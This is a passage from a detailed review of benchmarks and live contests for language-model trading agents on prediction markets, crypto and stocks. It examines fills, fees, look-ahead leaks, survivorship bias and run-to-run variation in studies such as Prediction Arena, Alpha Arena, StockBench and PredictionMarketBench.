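That still leaves a large gap, but the Polymarket average includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded there and so returned zero. The other five lost 1.4% on average. They also traded much less, making 481 trades in four weeks, or about 17 a day, compared with about 51 a day for the six Kalshi accounts. An account held mostly in cash can't lose much, however bad the trading decisions are. Loss per dollar wagered would be a better comparison.

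Several other things changed at the same time. On Kalshi the agents chose from a fixed list, and weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. On Polymarket they could search the whole exchange, and they had extra tools for storing beliefs about markets and making plans. Weather contracts settle within days, so an agent can lose its stake and bet again many times in a month, while the price of a longer contract may barely move. Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of better market selection from that of more favourable prices. Giving the agents the same fixed list on both exchanges, and then adding the search tools on one, would separate some of these causes.

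Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket, which *Prediction Arena* presents as the highest rate on either exchange, but the account lost 1.85%. It made only 18 trades there, so the win rate must be either five out of seven settled positions or ten out of fourteen.

### Real fills and paper fills

Zhang and colleagues report that the exchanges frequently rejected the agents' orders because nobody was offering contracts at the price they wanted. Suppose an agent reads a promising forecast and orders 500 contracts at 60 cents, but other traders have seen the same forecast and the cheapest offer is now 66 cents. The live order fails. A simulator that ignores the order book fills it at 60 cents, then records a profit of several cents per contract when it updates the price. The simulated account therefore gains money precisely when a real trader would have been too late.

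An agent can also get stuck in a position because too few traders will take the other side, as may happen when it tries to sell after bad news. Some replay tests try to reproduce this with a recorded order book, but live trading doesn't require assumptions about who would have traded.

Four newer models entered *Prediction Arena* on March 6 with simulated money, making trades that used live prices and always went through. After three days on Kalshi, GPT-5.4 had gained 1.22% from five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 had lost 0.11% from 46, and GLM-5 had lost 4.09% from 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi but gained 6.02% on Polymarket, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06% there.

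Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing these results with those of the six live accounts, because guaranteed fills gave the newer models an advantage and three days is too short a period. Yet in their conclusion they cite Gemini's 6.02% as showing that a model's capabilities depend heavily on the format of the test. They estimate that chance price movements alone can produce a 5% difference in three days. The effect of guaranteed fills is also unmeasured, because the simulated and real accounts used different models on mostly different dates. Sending each of one model's decisions to both a real and a simulated account would measure that effect directly.

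Trading with real money doesn't produce more independent outcomes, however. The 700 settled positions amount to about two per model per day, and most of them depended on the weather in a few American cities. If New York is warmer than forecast one afternoon, every agent that bet on a cold day there loses at once. The 15% cap offers little protection because it applies to each market separately, and an agent can hold several contracts that depend on the same temperature. The ranking is therefore based on well under 700 separate bets. A later section shows how many a test needs.

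### Two fleets of agents run by their users

In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting its users' agents trade event contracts through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The largest record of how such agents behave is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who built two trading systems and followed them over about six months, with a gap between the two.

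In the first system, DX Terminal Pro, users put real ETH, the Ethereum network's currency, into 3,505 vaults. A vault is a blockchain account that an agent trades for its owner. From February 26 to March 18, 2026, the agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens that often take their names from jokes and have no business behind them. Every agent ran on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Owners could write a strategy and set five sliders, including risk and trade size. About every five minutes, each agent bought, sold or did nothing.

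Only 16.2% of the vaults finished with a profit, and Barton and colleagues report that the median vault returned 0.492 times the money invested. But users withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited, so the largest deposits probably did much better than the median vault or were withdrawn early.

Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. The fleet made about 300,000 trades, or 87 per active vault. If a typical trade moved a third of the vault's money, fees alone would have taken

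1 − (1 − 0.023/3)⁸⁷ ≈ 49%

of it. An agent whose picks were no better or worse than chance would then have ended up close to the observed median.

Barton and colleagues compared 4,096 purchases with earlier price movements, which gives better evidence about the picks themselves. The agents tended to buy tokens that had just risen, and tokens that had risen more in the previous four hours did slightly worse afterwards.

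The 3,505 vaults also provide far fewer than 3,505 independent tests. On March 1, 1,544 of them bought the same token, FEET, within one hour. That many orders can move the price of a small token. An earlier paper by the same group, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), lists this effect among the things simulations usually leave out, along with repeated fees and irreversible trades.

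The second system, DXAP, ran between 91 and 117 agents at a time from June 8 to August 15, 2026. Most used Qwen3.7 Plus and traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. A perpetual future follows the price of an asset and never expires. The trader deposits only part of the position's value, so with fivefold leverage a 1% fall in price costs 5% of the deposit. If the deposit runs low, the exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, the position.

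Most DXAP accounts held $10,000 in simulated money, and only six of the 19 users traded with real money. The simulator filled orders at the current price with no slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get. It also left out funding, the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other, and liquidated positions much later than Hyperliquid would have. These simplifications probably helped the agents on the whole, but by July 26 the fleet had still lost $217,000 with fees at a common rate, and would have lost $148,000 without fees.

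Forced liquidations ended only 205 of 6,400 positions but accounted for 74% of the gross losses. The agents typically used the same fivefold leverage in calm and volatile markets, which was a sizing mistake. Barton and colleagues split the agents by trading style, prompt and starting date, and found no group whose gains they could distinguish from zero.

Over one week in August, 15% of the agents' accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of Hyperliquid's retail traders. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out traders who lost heavily and quit. On the other hand, the human traders paid for slippage and funding, and most of the agents didn't.

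Much of what the agents did, and therefore part of their profit or loss, depended on the software around the model. DXAP showed each agent the three assets that had risen most, and agents bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The risk slider largely determined how much leverage they used, even though the model placed the orders. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, though none of the exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable.

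To compare newer models, Barton and colleagues saved 416 decision points from the live system and gave them to Claude Fable 5, Qwen3.7 Plus and another Qwen model. They measured each answer's regret, the gap between the chosen trade and the best one available. Average regret was between 2.63% and 2.65% for all three models, too close to separate them. When the models had to trade and got the same question three times, Claude changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in more than 90%. None of them picked better than chance, so the test may only show that those prices were unpredictable. The test also replayed seven days of trading, so it doesn't show what the newer models would earn with real money.

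Other studies labelled "live" also mix real and simulated trades. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* flags its 5,035 real-money fills but analyses them together with the rest of the fleet's trades. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) covers agents from the trading company Hygentra. Real orders made up 18% of their positions, and the reported returns exclude funding costs.

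### Alpha Arena

The best-known public contest with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency perpetuals on Hyperliquid with $10,000 each. Nof1 chose real money because paper trading can't reproduce all the problems of execution, according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The models received prices and technical indicators every two to three minutes but no news. In trial runs they had traded so often that fees dominated the results, so Nof1 changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades and allowed leverage. Using leverage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought about $67,000 worth of bitcoin with an account of $10,259, and a price rise of less than 3% then added about 18% to the account. Two weeks later, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer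 Losses in Trading Tournament*, Claude finished with $5,799. Qwen3 Max won with $12,231, DeepSeek ended with $10,489, and the other three lost between 46% and 59%. Nof1 warns that one short season can't establish which model trades best.

A follow-up called Season 1.5 began in November 2025. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes eight models in four parallel contests on US stocks, with $320,000 at stake. One contest emphasised protecting capital, another required high leverage, and a third let the models see their rivals' results. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the models together lost about a third of the money, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports. Grok 4.20 achieved the best result, making 158 trades in the contest that showed rivals' results. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same prompt, although it had won the first season with 43, according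 to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

Other contests have produced similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests between AI models, according to ThinkAdvisor. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. The winners' results alone therefore make AI trading look much more profitable than the results of all the models do. Sina reports that Nof1 plans a second season with web search and longer reasoning, but that it had not started by November 27, 2026.

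## Replaying a stock market with news in the right order

Unlike the live contests, a replay lets researchers test every model on the same days, but they have to choose between a short period after the models' training cutoffs and a longer one that the models may have memorized in training.

### Recent months or remembered decades

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replays the 82 trading days from March 3 to June 30, 2025, which fall after the training cutoffs of the models tested. The team chose recent months because GPT-5, when asked without a search tool how Apple's shares moved in 2021, had answered correctly. Each agent starts with $100,000 and trades 20 large companies from the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an American stock index. Every morning it receives opening prices, its own recent actions and up to five news articles per stock from the previous 48 hours. It can request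 further figures, such as dividends, for stocks it chooses, then buys or sells at the opening price with no trading costs.

Chen and colleagues ran each of 13 models three times. Splitting the money equally among the 20 stocks on the first day and holding them gained 0.4%. Eight models did better on average, led by Qwen3-235B-Thinking with 2.5%, while GPT-5 gained 0.3%. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggle to beat buying and holding, but in their results section that most succeed. The figures support the results section, though the margins are small compared with the differences between runs of the same model. Kimi-K2 gained 1.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points between runs. For GPT-OSS-120B the standard deviation was 3.9 points, and Chen and colleagues report its average return as −0.9%, −0.4% and −1.2% in different parts of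 the paper, although the settings appear to be the same.

The ranking also depended on the period. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, GPT-OSS-120B ranked last in a falling market (January to April 2025) and first in a rising one (May to August). Every model trailed buy-and-hold in the falling market and beat it in the rising one.

StockBench's original test window is already out of date for some newer models. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the training cutoff at about July 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, so both models' training data may include information about that window. Chen and colleagues plan to keep moving the window forward, but scores from different editions will come from different market periods.

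In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, with FINSABER, their framework for replaying the market from 2004 to 2024. Each agent's developers had tested it for six months on five or six stocks.

Li and colleagues first repeated the earlier test, which covered October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem had a published gain of 61.8% on Tesla, but in the repeat it gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. Both results still beat holding Tesla stock, which fell 20.5%. On Microsoft, FinMem had a published gain of 23.3%, but in the repeat it lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o, both worse than the 21.2% gain from holding the stock.

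The long test used new stocks every year, chosen from the companies then in the S&P 500. With five random stocks a year, buying and holding returned 6.7% annually, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. With stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent returned 14.0% and buying and holding 9.9%.

Li and colleagues play down that last result because FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was only 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buy-and-hold, and they call for better risk management. But FinAgent also had lower volatility and a smaller maximum drawdown than buy-and-hold. A higher return with lower volatility should give a higher Sharpe ratio, so the low figure probably comes from averaging the ratios of separate stocks and years. For example, if an agent hardly trades a stock all year and gains 1% with 1% volatility, its Sharpe ratio is −2 at the 3% risk-free rate that Li and colleagues use. A few such cases can pull down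 the average even if the agent took almost no risk in them.

The same averaging affects their conclusion that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The second half of that conclusion also has little data behind it. They count a year as a bear market if the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, and 2008 is probably the only such year in the sample. (A fund that tracks the index lost 18.6% in 2022.)

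Li and colleagues acknowledge that models such as GPT-4o may have been trained on text about the test years, but argue that this could only have helped the agents, so the poor results are still valid. That argument is reasonable for a negative finding, but it doesn't support a positive one such as FinAgent's 14.0%, which could come from skill, memory or luck. It also doesn't make a ranking of two models fair if one remembers more about those years than the other.

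### Three frozen markets

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, uses both kinds of window. It replays three periods: 2020, when the market crashed and rebounded; 2022, when it fell; and January 2 to November 11, 2026, when it mostly rose. All six models tested have cutoffs after 2022, so they may remember the first two periods. Wang also runs every period with company names and dates hidden.

Each period is a fixed set of files with prices and news for 56 large American companies. Each run's record includes a hash of every file, a short code that changes if the file changes, so researchers can confirm that two agents traded on the same data. The record also keeps every reply from the model, so anyone can recompute the account's history without calling the model again. Wang did this for all 91 runs in the main study and recovered every recorded trade. Wang doesn't redistribute the headlines, which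 come from a licensed feed, so outsiders who want to test a new model on the same news would presumably need access to that feed.

The agent starts with $100,000, decides after every fifth market close, and can hold up to ten stocks. Its orders fill at the next day's opening price. Besides the market-impact charge described earlier, each trade costs 0.05% plus a tenth of the overnight price change. If a stock closes at $100 and opens at $102, for example, the trade costs about 0.25%.

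At each decision, the prompt shows up to three headlines per stock from the past 72 hours, all published before the market close, which is 16:00 in New York on most days. If a headline has a date but no time, the software dates it to the end of that day. If it has a time but no time zone, the software reads the time as New York time. Because UTC is four or five hours ahead of New York, a headline stamped in UTC without a time zone appears a few hours late rather than early.

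### Companies chosen with hindsight

Wang's 56 companies are among the largest in the United States today, so choosing them used information from after 2020. Money split equally among them gained 40.1% in 2020, while SPY gained 17.2%. An investor in January 2020 could have bought the same shares but could not have known which companies would still be this large in 2026. A list drawn up afterwards leaves out companies that failed or shrank, a problem called survivorship bias.

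In 2022 the 56 stocks lost 12.4% and SPY lost 18.6%. In 2026 they gained 11.4%, slightly less than SPY's 12.1%. The stocks' advantage over SPY was largest in 2020, the oldest period, as expected for a list made in 2026. Part of the 2020 gap may have other causes, since SPY puts more money into the biggest companies while the 56-stock portfolio splits it equally. An agent restricted to these stocks should still be compared with an equal split among them as well as with SPY. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% in 2020 with names hidden, more than SPY but far less than the equal split.

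Survivorship bias also appears in other markets. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2026) compared the current members of an Indian index of smaller companies with all 1,437 stocks estimated to have belonged to it between 2016 and 2025. The current members returned 26.2% a year, and the full group returned 21.2%. The full group includes companies that left because they had grown too large, so the bias doesn't come only from leaving out failures.

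FINSABER avoids most of this by using past membership lists and including companies that no longer trade. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark of investment research tasks, also requires listing status, index membership and industry classifications to match the historical date. Even with a correct list, survivorship bias in a model's training text can make the model systematically favor some companies, according to *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026).

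### When a record became available

A replay must hide a company report from the agent until it is published, as with the British growth figures in the first section. If the company publishes the report in May and corrects it in August, a replay of June must show the uncorrected version. *BuySideFlow* points out that excluding later records isn't enough, because the software can still pick an outdated version or drop a record it needs to reconstruct the past.

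Cai and colleagues deal with this by giving every record in *OpenPM* an availability time. A record enters a decision at time T only if

availability time ≤ T.

Company filings become available when the SEC's system accepts them, and news becomes available 30 minutes after publication. Economic statistics appear in the version that existed on the day. The agent manages $1 million and can choose only from companies in the S&P 500 at that moment. It buys at the ask and sells at the bid.

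*OpenPM* covers 44 trading days, from March 2 to May 1, 2026. In its main experiment, an analyst model scores stocks in several separate calls, each using one kind of evidence, and another model builds a portfolio from the scores. Cai and colleagues saved the scores and gave the same ones to five portfolio-building models. Four of the five beat an equal split among the top-scoring stocks when GPT-5 was the analyst, but none did when DeepSeek-V3.2 was.

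All 90 results come from portfolios bought on one date and held for the same two months, so a few stocks that rose or fell sharply could explain much of the difference, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. When the five models could trade every day using DeepSeek-V3.2's analysis, GPT-5 went from best to worst. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with a gain of 13.7%, while SPY gained 5.8%.

### Five minutes after the close

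Wang tested a simple rule on the 2026 data to see how much availability times matter. When a headline reports that a company beat expectations or raised its outlook, the rule buys the stock and holds it for one day. After a miss or a lowered outlook, it sells the stock short, which means betting that the price will fall.

Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 16:00 and it reports strong profits at 16:05. The next day the shares open at $104 and close at $103.90. A test that matches headlines to prices by date pairs the report with the $100 close and records a gain of 3.9%, as if the shares had been bought at that price. A real trader who bought at the next open would have paid $104 and lost about 0.1% by the close.

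When Wang matched headlines by date and traded from one close to the next, the rule earned an average of 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade. When Wang put the headlines in order of publication and started trades at the next open, it lost an average of 6.7 basis points per trade.

The 178 headlines that came out after the close account for the difference. They earned 103.0 basis points each when matched by date and lost 8.3 when matched by publication time. If each of them produced one of the 444 trades in the date-matched version, the other 266 trades lost an average of

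(178 × 103.0 − 444 × 32.0) / 266 ≈ 15.5

basis points. The rule's whole profit then came from trading on news before it existed.

The two versions differ in both the timing of the news and the price of the trade. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one rule at a time in tests that used only daily prices and volumes. Letting a simple linear model trade at the same close that it used for its forecast barely changed its Sharpe ratio on American stocks. But when they gave it the whole day's prices and let it trade at that morning's open, the ratio rose from 0.68 to more than 22. This kind of error matters if the price moves between the recorded trade and the arrival of the information. The price has little time to move between a close and a trade at that close, but companies often report their results in the evening, so a trade at the close that uses that day's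 news may rely on information that came out later.

In Wang's data, 39% of the headlines with new information about earnings came out after the close, compared with 1% of those about analyst ratings. Wang also measured next-day returns after good and bad news about earnings and company forecasts in each of the three periods, and matching by date gave the higher return in all 12 comparisons.

An agent that trades faster might still profit from such news. For ten heavily covered companies in 2026, Wang found that prices moved an average of 0.40% in the direction of earnings and forecast news within about an hour. A trader who entered after that hour and held until the next day's close would have made another 0.41% on average after costs. This later move was as large as the first hour's, though Wang describes it as too small to measure. With only 143 such events, the average gain is too uncertain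 to distinguish from zero.

### Checking for leaks with a random future

Even with correct timestamps, a programming error can let later data into the prompt. To look for such errors, Wang takes a finished run, picks a cut day, and replaces every later price and headline with random ones. The software then replays the run using the model's recorded replies. Every prompt up to the cut day must match the original character for character. If one changes, it must have contained data from after the cut day.

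The check reuses the recorded replies, so it needs no new calls to the model. This also keeps the agent's trades the same, whereas new calls might produce different orders and change the later prompts for reasons unrelated to a leak.

Choosing the wrong cut day can hide a leak. Suppose the agent decides on days 5, 10 and 15, and an error adds the next day's return to each prompt. The day-10 prompt then contains the return for day 11. If the cut comes after day 12, day 11 keeps its real price and the day-10 prompt doesn't change. The day-15 prompt does change, but the check ignores it because it comes after the cut. If the cut comes after day 10 instead, day 11 gets a random price and the check finds the leak.

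Wang's software originally placed its cuts 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period. To test it, Wang planted four kinds of error in four runs from each period, which makes 48 leaks:

- The first matched headlines to prices by date.
- The second added the next day's returns to the prompt.
- The third read headline times as four hours earlier than they were.
- The fourth dated one headline in twenty three days too early.

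The original cuts caught 36 of the 48 leaks. The 12 they missed were all in 2026, where no cut fell on a decision day and the check caught only the headlines dated three days early. When every cut was moved to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms on the unaltered software.

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) defines the property this check tests for. A trading program is free of look-ahead if its decision at any given moment can never be changed by altering data that only becomes available later. The paper proves that no procedure can determine this for every program, although programs written in a restricted language can be certified. Wang's check tests three cut days per run, so it could miss a leak that affects only a few other days.

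The check can't detect some leaks. If the news feed gives an evening headline a morning timestamp, the check treats the headline as old news and leaves it in place. It also can't detect survivorship bias, because the random future contains the same 56 companies, or leaks from the model's memory, because it only compares prompts.

### Does the news help?

To measure the value of the news, Chen and colleagues reran two models in *StockBench* with parts of their input removed. Without news, Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed at −1.2%. When they also removed the company figures, the returns fell to 0.6% and −3.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that both sources are important. But Kimi-K2's return varied by 1.7 points between identical runs, so even with three runs per version, a difference of half a point could easily be chance.

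Wang ran a larger experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model traded the three periods three times with names hidden, for a total of 18 runs with normal news. Wang then repeated all 18 runs with each of three changes: no news, news about the wrong company, and news matched by date. In the wrong-company version, the software swapped news between stocks and changed the names in the headlines to match. In the date-matched version, the agent also received headlines from the evening after the close, but its orders still filled at the next open.

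The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, from the matching runs with normal news. The last column shows the change in how far the average trade beat SPY over five days. Brackets show 95% intervals, roughly the range of true differences consistent with the results.

| Change | Total return | Five-day return per trade |
|---|---|---|
| No news | −0.3 [−3.4, +2.7] | +0.09 [−0.08, +0.24] |
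| Wrong company's news | −2.2 [−5.3, +1.1] | +0.15 [−0.05, +0.38] |
| News matched by date | −1.4 [−4.4, +1.9] | +0.05 [−0.08, +0.19] |

Wang concludes that the agents earned as much without their headlines. The intervals support only the weaker conclusion that any effect was too small for 18 pairs of runs to detect. The first row is consistent with news raising an agent's return over a period by 3.4 points, lowering it by 2.7, or not changing it. The experiment can't rule out a benefit of two points a year, which many investors would pay for. The 18 pairs also cover only three markets and two models, so the results for other years or models could differ by more than the intervals suggest.

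A smaller experiment in the same paper had a result in the opposite direction. When GPT-5.6 Luna traded nine stocks and index funds without headlines, its return averaged 9.5 points lower than with them over six pairs, with an interval from −24.5 to +0.9. Its prompt still included a numerical news score. This interval also includes zero, but it extends to a very large benefit from headlines.

The date-matched runs show how a leak can leave returns unchanged. Trades in stocks with evening headlines did no better than SPY over five days when measured from the next open, because the opening price already reflected the news. Measured from the earlier close, they beat SPY by 0.53%. Wang notes that this isn't statistically significant, but it would be a large gain per trade if real. Filling orders at the next open therefore keeps headlines that arrive too early from inflating returns.

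The news did have some measurable effects on risk. Without headlines, the agents' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger (interval 0.2 to 1.5). With evening headlines, it was 1.1 points larger (0.4 to 1.8), and the maximum drawdown was 2.0 points larger (0.4 to 3.4). It's hard to see why both removing news and adding more of it would increase the worst loss. Wang compared seven measures of risk or exposure for each of the three changes, and about one of those 21 comparisons should appear significant by chance. Chance could plausibly explain the no-news result, but it is a less plausible explanation for the evening headlines, where risk was higher on five of the seven measures.

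More runs would narrow the intervals, whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. Measuring the effect of removing the news to within one point would take about 170 pairs instead of 18. If all of those runs replayed the same three periods, they would measure the effect more precisely for those markets but wouldn't show how much the news helps in others.

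## Replaying a prediction market's order book

Wang's stock replay can fill orders at a recorded opening price because large companies' shares trade in huge volumes. Prediction markets often have far fewer contracts on offer, so Arora and Malpani built PredictionMarketBench to replay the order book. It uses data from Kalshi, the exchange where six models lost real money in *Prediction Arena*.

### Inside an episode

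An episode covers one event, such as the day's highest temperature in New York, and all the contracts on it. Four files hold everything the simulator needs:

- The metadata file lists the contracts, the start and end times, the starting cash and the version of the fee rules.
- The order book file contains snapshots of the standing offers.
- The trades file contains the transactions that took place.
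- The settlement file gives the final outcome of each contract.

The simulator replays the recorded events in timestamp order and uses sequence numbers to break ties. In the published runs, it stops every five minutes to call the agent, which can place market or limit orders. A market order accepts the best offers available. A limit order sets the worst price the agent will accept, and the agent can choose whether any unfilled part stays in the book or lapses. At the end, the simulator settles the contracts at their recorded outcomes.

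The replay pauses while the model answers. On a live exchange, a model that takes 20 seconds to reply trades on a book that is 20 seconds old, and Arora and Malpani list this delay among the things they leave out. The agent also can't act between calls, so if a team scores, it can't withdraw an offer until the next call. In their college football episode, an average of about 380 trades took place between calls. The agent's profit or loss therefore depends partly on the five-minute interval between calls.

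### Which resting orders fill

A market order is easy to simulate because the recorded book shows what was on offer. A resting order is harder because it was never in the real book, so the simulator has to estimate whether anyone would have traded with it. In Arora and Malpani's simulator, a resting order joins the queue behind the volume already displayed at its price, and recorded trades determine when it reaches the front.

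Suppose the book shows bids for 300 contracts at 59 cents, and the agent adds a bid for 100 at the same price. Someone in the record then sells 200 contracts at 59 cents, which leaves 100 ahead of the agent. The next seller sells 150, so the traders ahead get 100 and the agent gets 50. If the price then rises and nobody else sells at 59 cents, the rest of the agent's order never fills.

This rule also captures the maker's risk of buying just after bad news, because the recorded rush of sellers fills the agent's bid.

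Cancelled orders are harder to handle. If the displayed volume at 59 cents drops from 300 to 200 without a trade, somebody withdrew 100 contracts, but the snapshots don't show whether they were ahead of the agent or behind it. *Order-book modelling and market making strategies* (2018), which tests a maker's strategy on recorded data, reports that trying to identify cancelled orders by matching quantities brought only a marginal improvement. Arora and Malpani used a queue setting called "trade_only", which suggests that only trades move an order forward. If so, their simulator is somewhat too strict, because cancellations would sometimes have moved the agent up.

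Episodes also differ in how often snapshots update the queue. The Bitcoin episode has about 50 snapshots for every trade, while the college football episode has about 20 trades for every snapshot. The displayed volume in the football episode may therefore be badly out of date when the agent's order joins the queue.

A Polymarket replay needs both the blockchain's record of trades and an archive of the public data feed. According to *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026), the exchange matches orders on its own system and then settles the trades on a blockchain. The blockchain keeps the trades permanently, but matching systems of this kind keep no permanent records, according to *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), so the past order book has to come from the archived feed.

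Even with such an archive, it can be unclear whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. The simulator needs this information because a resting bid fills only when a seller starts the trade. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) compared 28 days of order-book updates with the blockchain record and found that the direction inferred from the updates was right only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The blockchain record identifies the buyer and seller in each trade and which of them was the taker, so a replay should take the direction from there.

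### What a trade costs

Arora and Malpani's simulator charges a taker

0.07 × p × (1 − p)

dollars per contract, where p is the price in dollars. A maker pays a quarter of that, or 0.0175 × p × (1 − p). The taker fee is highest for a 50-cent contract, at 1.75 cents, and falls towards zero as the price approaches 0 or $1.

An agent that buys 100 Yes contracts at 60 cents as a taker pays $60 plus a fee of

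0.07 × 100 × 0.60 × 0.40 = $1.68.

The contracts pay $100 if the event happens, so the agent breaks even at a probability of 61.7%, not 60%. If it posts a bid at 60 cents and waits for a seller, the fee is 42 cents and the break-even probability is 60.4%. Selling before settlement incurs a second fee. If prices are in whole cents and the agent is a taker in both trades, it has to sell contracts bought at 60 cents for at least 64 cents to make a profit, because at 63 cents the two fees exceed the gain.

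The taker fee is 0.07 × (1 − p) as a share of the money spent, which is 0.7% for a contract at 90 cents and 6.3% for one at 10 cents. Dubach found that typical spreads on Polymarket, relative to price, were also more than three times as wide for contracts below 10 cents as for those near 50 cents. An agent that tends to buy long shots therefore needs a larger forecasting advantage to cover its costs.

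The taker formula matches Kalshi's general rate. The same formula appears in an older fee schedule that Kalshi filed with the CFTC. InGame's comparison, last verified on September 1, 2026, still lists it, with no fee at settlement. Kalshi charges half the usual rate for contracts on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100.

The maker fee varies more. InGame gives it as a quarter of the taker fee, but Kalshi's help page *Fees* says it applies only in some markets, and *Series Fee Changes*, documentation from the data company Allium, treats zero as the standard maker rate. *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kalshi began charging makers half the taker rate on most parlays, which are contracts that pay only if several events all happen. A simulator that charges every maker a quarter of the taker fee will therefore be wrong in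 some markets, and will overcharge makers by up to 0.44 cents per contract where they trade free. A replay could use Allium's log of fee changes, which starts in October 2025, to apply the rate in force on the day of each trade.

Rounding also makes small orders slightly more expensive. Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* explains that most accounts hold whole cents, so an agent that buys one contract at 60 cents pays 62 cents instead of 61.68. An order for 100 contracts comes to exactly $61.68 and needs no rounding.

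### Three traders and four events

Arora and Malpani published four episodes from January 2026 and ran three trading programs on them. One was an agent built on gpt-4.1-nano, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Another traded at random, buying or selling one to three contracts at a time. The third used Bollinger Bands, a standard rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average. It buys when the price falls about two standard deviations below the average of the last 20 prices, and sells or hedges when the price rises about as far above it.

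Each program started every episode with $1,000. The table shows its profit or loss in dollars, with the number of contracts traded in brackets.

| Episode | gpt-4.1-nano | Random trader | Bollinger Bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price | −64.79 (1,318) | −2.89 (32) | +64.10 (616) |
| New York temperature | +7.49 (234) | −0.75 (33) | +0.87 (80) |
| College football | −34.07 (145) | +0.62 (3) | 0.00 (0) |
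| NFL game | −19.25 (380) | −2.11 (15) | +1.71 (18) |
| Total | −110.62 (2,077) | −5.13 (83) | +66.68 (714) |

The model lost more than 20 times as much as the random trader, largely because it traded 25 times as many contracts (2,077). Its average loss per contract was smaller, at about 5.3 cents compared with about 6.2 cents for the random trader.

Fees explain at most a third of either loss. Even if the model had paid the maximum of 1.75 cents on all 2,077 contracts, the fees would have come to about $36. The rest came from spreads, poor choices and bad luck, but four events are too few to tell how much each contributed.

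The random trader also traded much less than its description implies, which makes it a weak baseline. It was supposed to trade at one call in ten, and the episodes allow about 2,150 calls, so it should have placed roughly 215 orders, but it placed only 45. A limit of ten contracts per market may have blocked some orders, but it can't explain why the program traded only three contracts in the college football episode. Perhaps the program ran for fewer steps than planned, or many of its orders failed.

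The model was prompted to look for prices that differed from its own probability estimates, but the software gave it only market data and the state of its account. It had no weather forecast for New York and no news about the football teams, although the benchmark allows agents to use outside data from the simulated date. An agent with so little information would usually do best by not trading, which here would have beaten both programs that lost money.

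The profit from Bollinger Bands is also weak evidence, since 96% of it came from the Bitcoin episode. That episode's 23 markets all depend on the price of Bitcoin over the same day and a half. A rule that bets on reversals will do well if the price moves up and down and badly if it keeps moving in one direction. The reported fill rate of 98.6% is another reason for caution, because it is surprisingly high for a rule that relied mainly on resting orders, which have to wait for another trader.

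Four episodes with one small, old model are too little evidence of how current models trade. Newer models could trade the same episodes, but their training data may include the results of the January games.

### What repeats exactly

Arora and Malpani describe their replay as deterministic. This is true of the simulator, because the same files, settings and orders always produce the same fills, fees and final balance. The random trader also repeats exactly, because its seed comes from the name of the episode.

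A model on a company's servers may give different answers to the same prompt. Arora and Malpani set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, so it should always pick the most likely next word. But the servers process many users' requests together, and how they group the requests can slightly change the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding. If two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks. The company may also update the model or its software without changing the model's name.

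A small change can then affect the rest of the run. If the model buys ten contracts instead of none, its next prompt will show different cash and holdings, which may lead to different orders later. If each call had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a different decision, an episode with 450 calls would repeat exactly only about 64% of the time.

Arora and Malpani save the model's tool calls, so other researchers can check the accounts without calling the model again, as they can with Wang's replay. The published results give only one total per episode, so measuring how much the totals vary between runs would require running the model several more times on each episode.

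### Traders who cannot react

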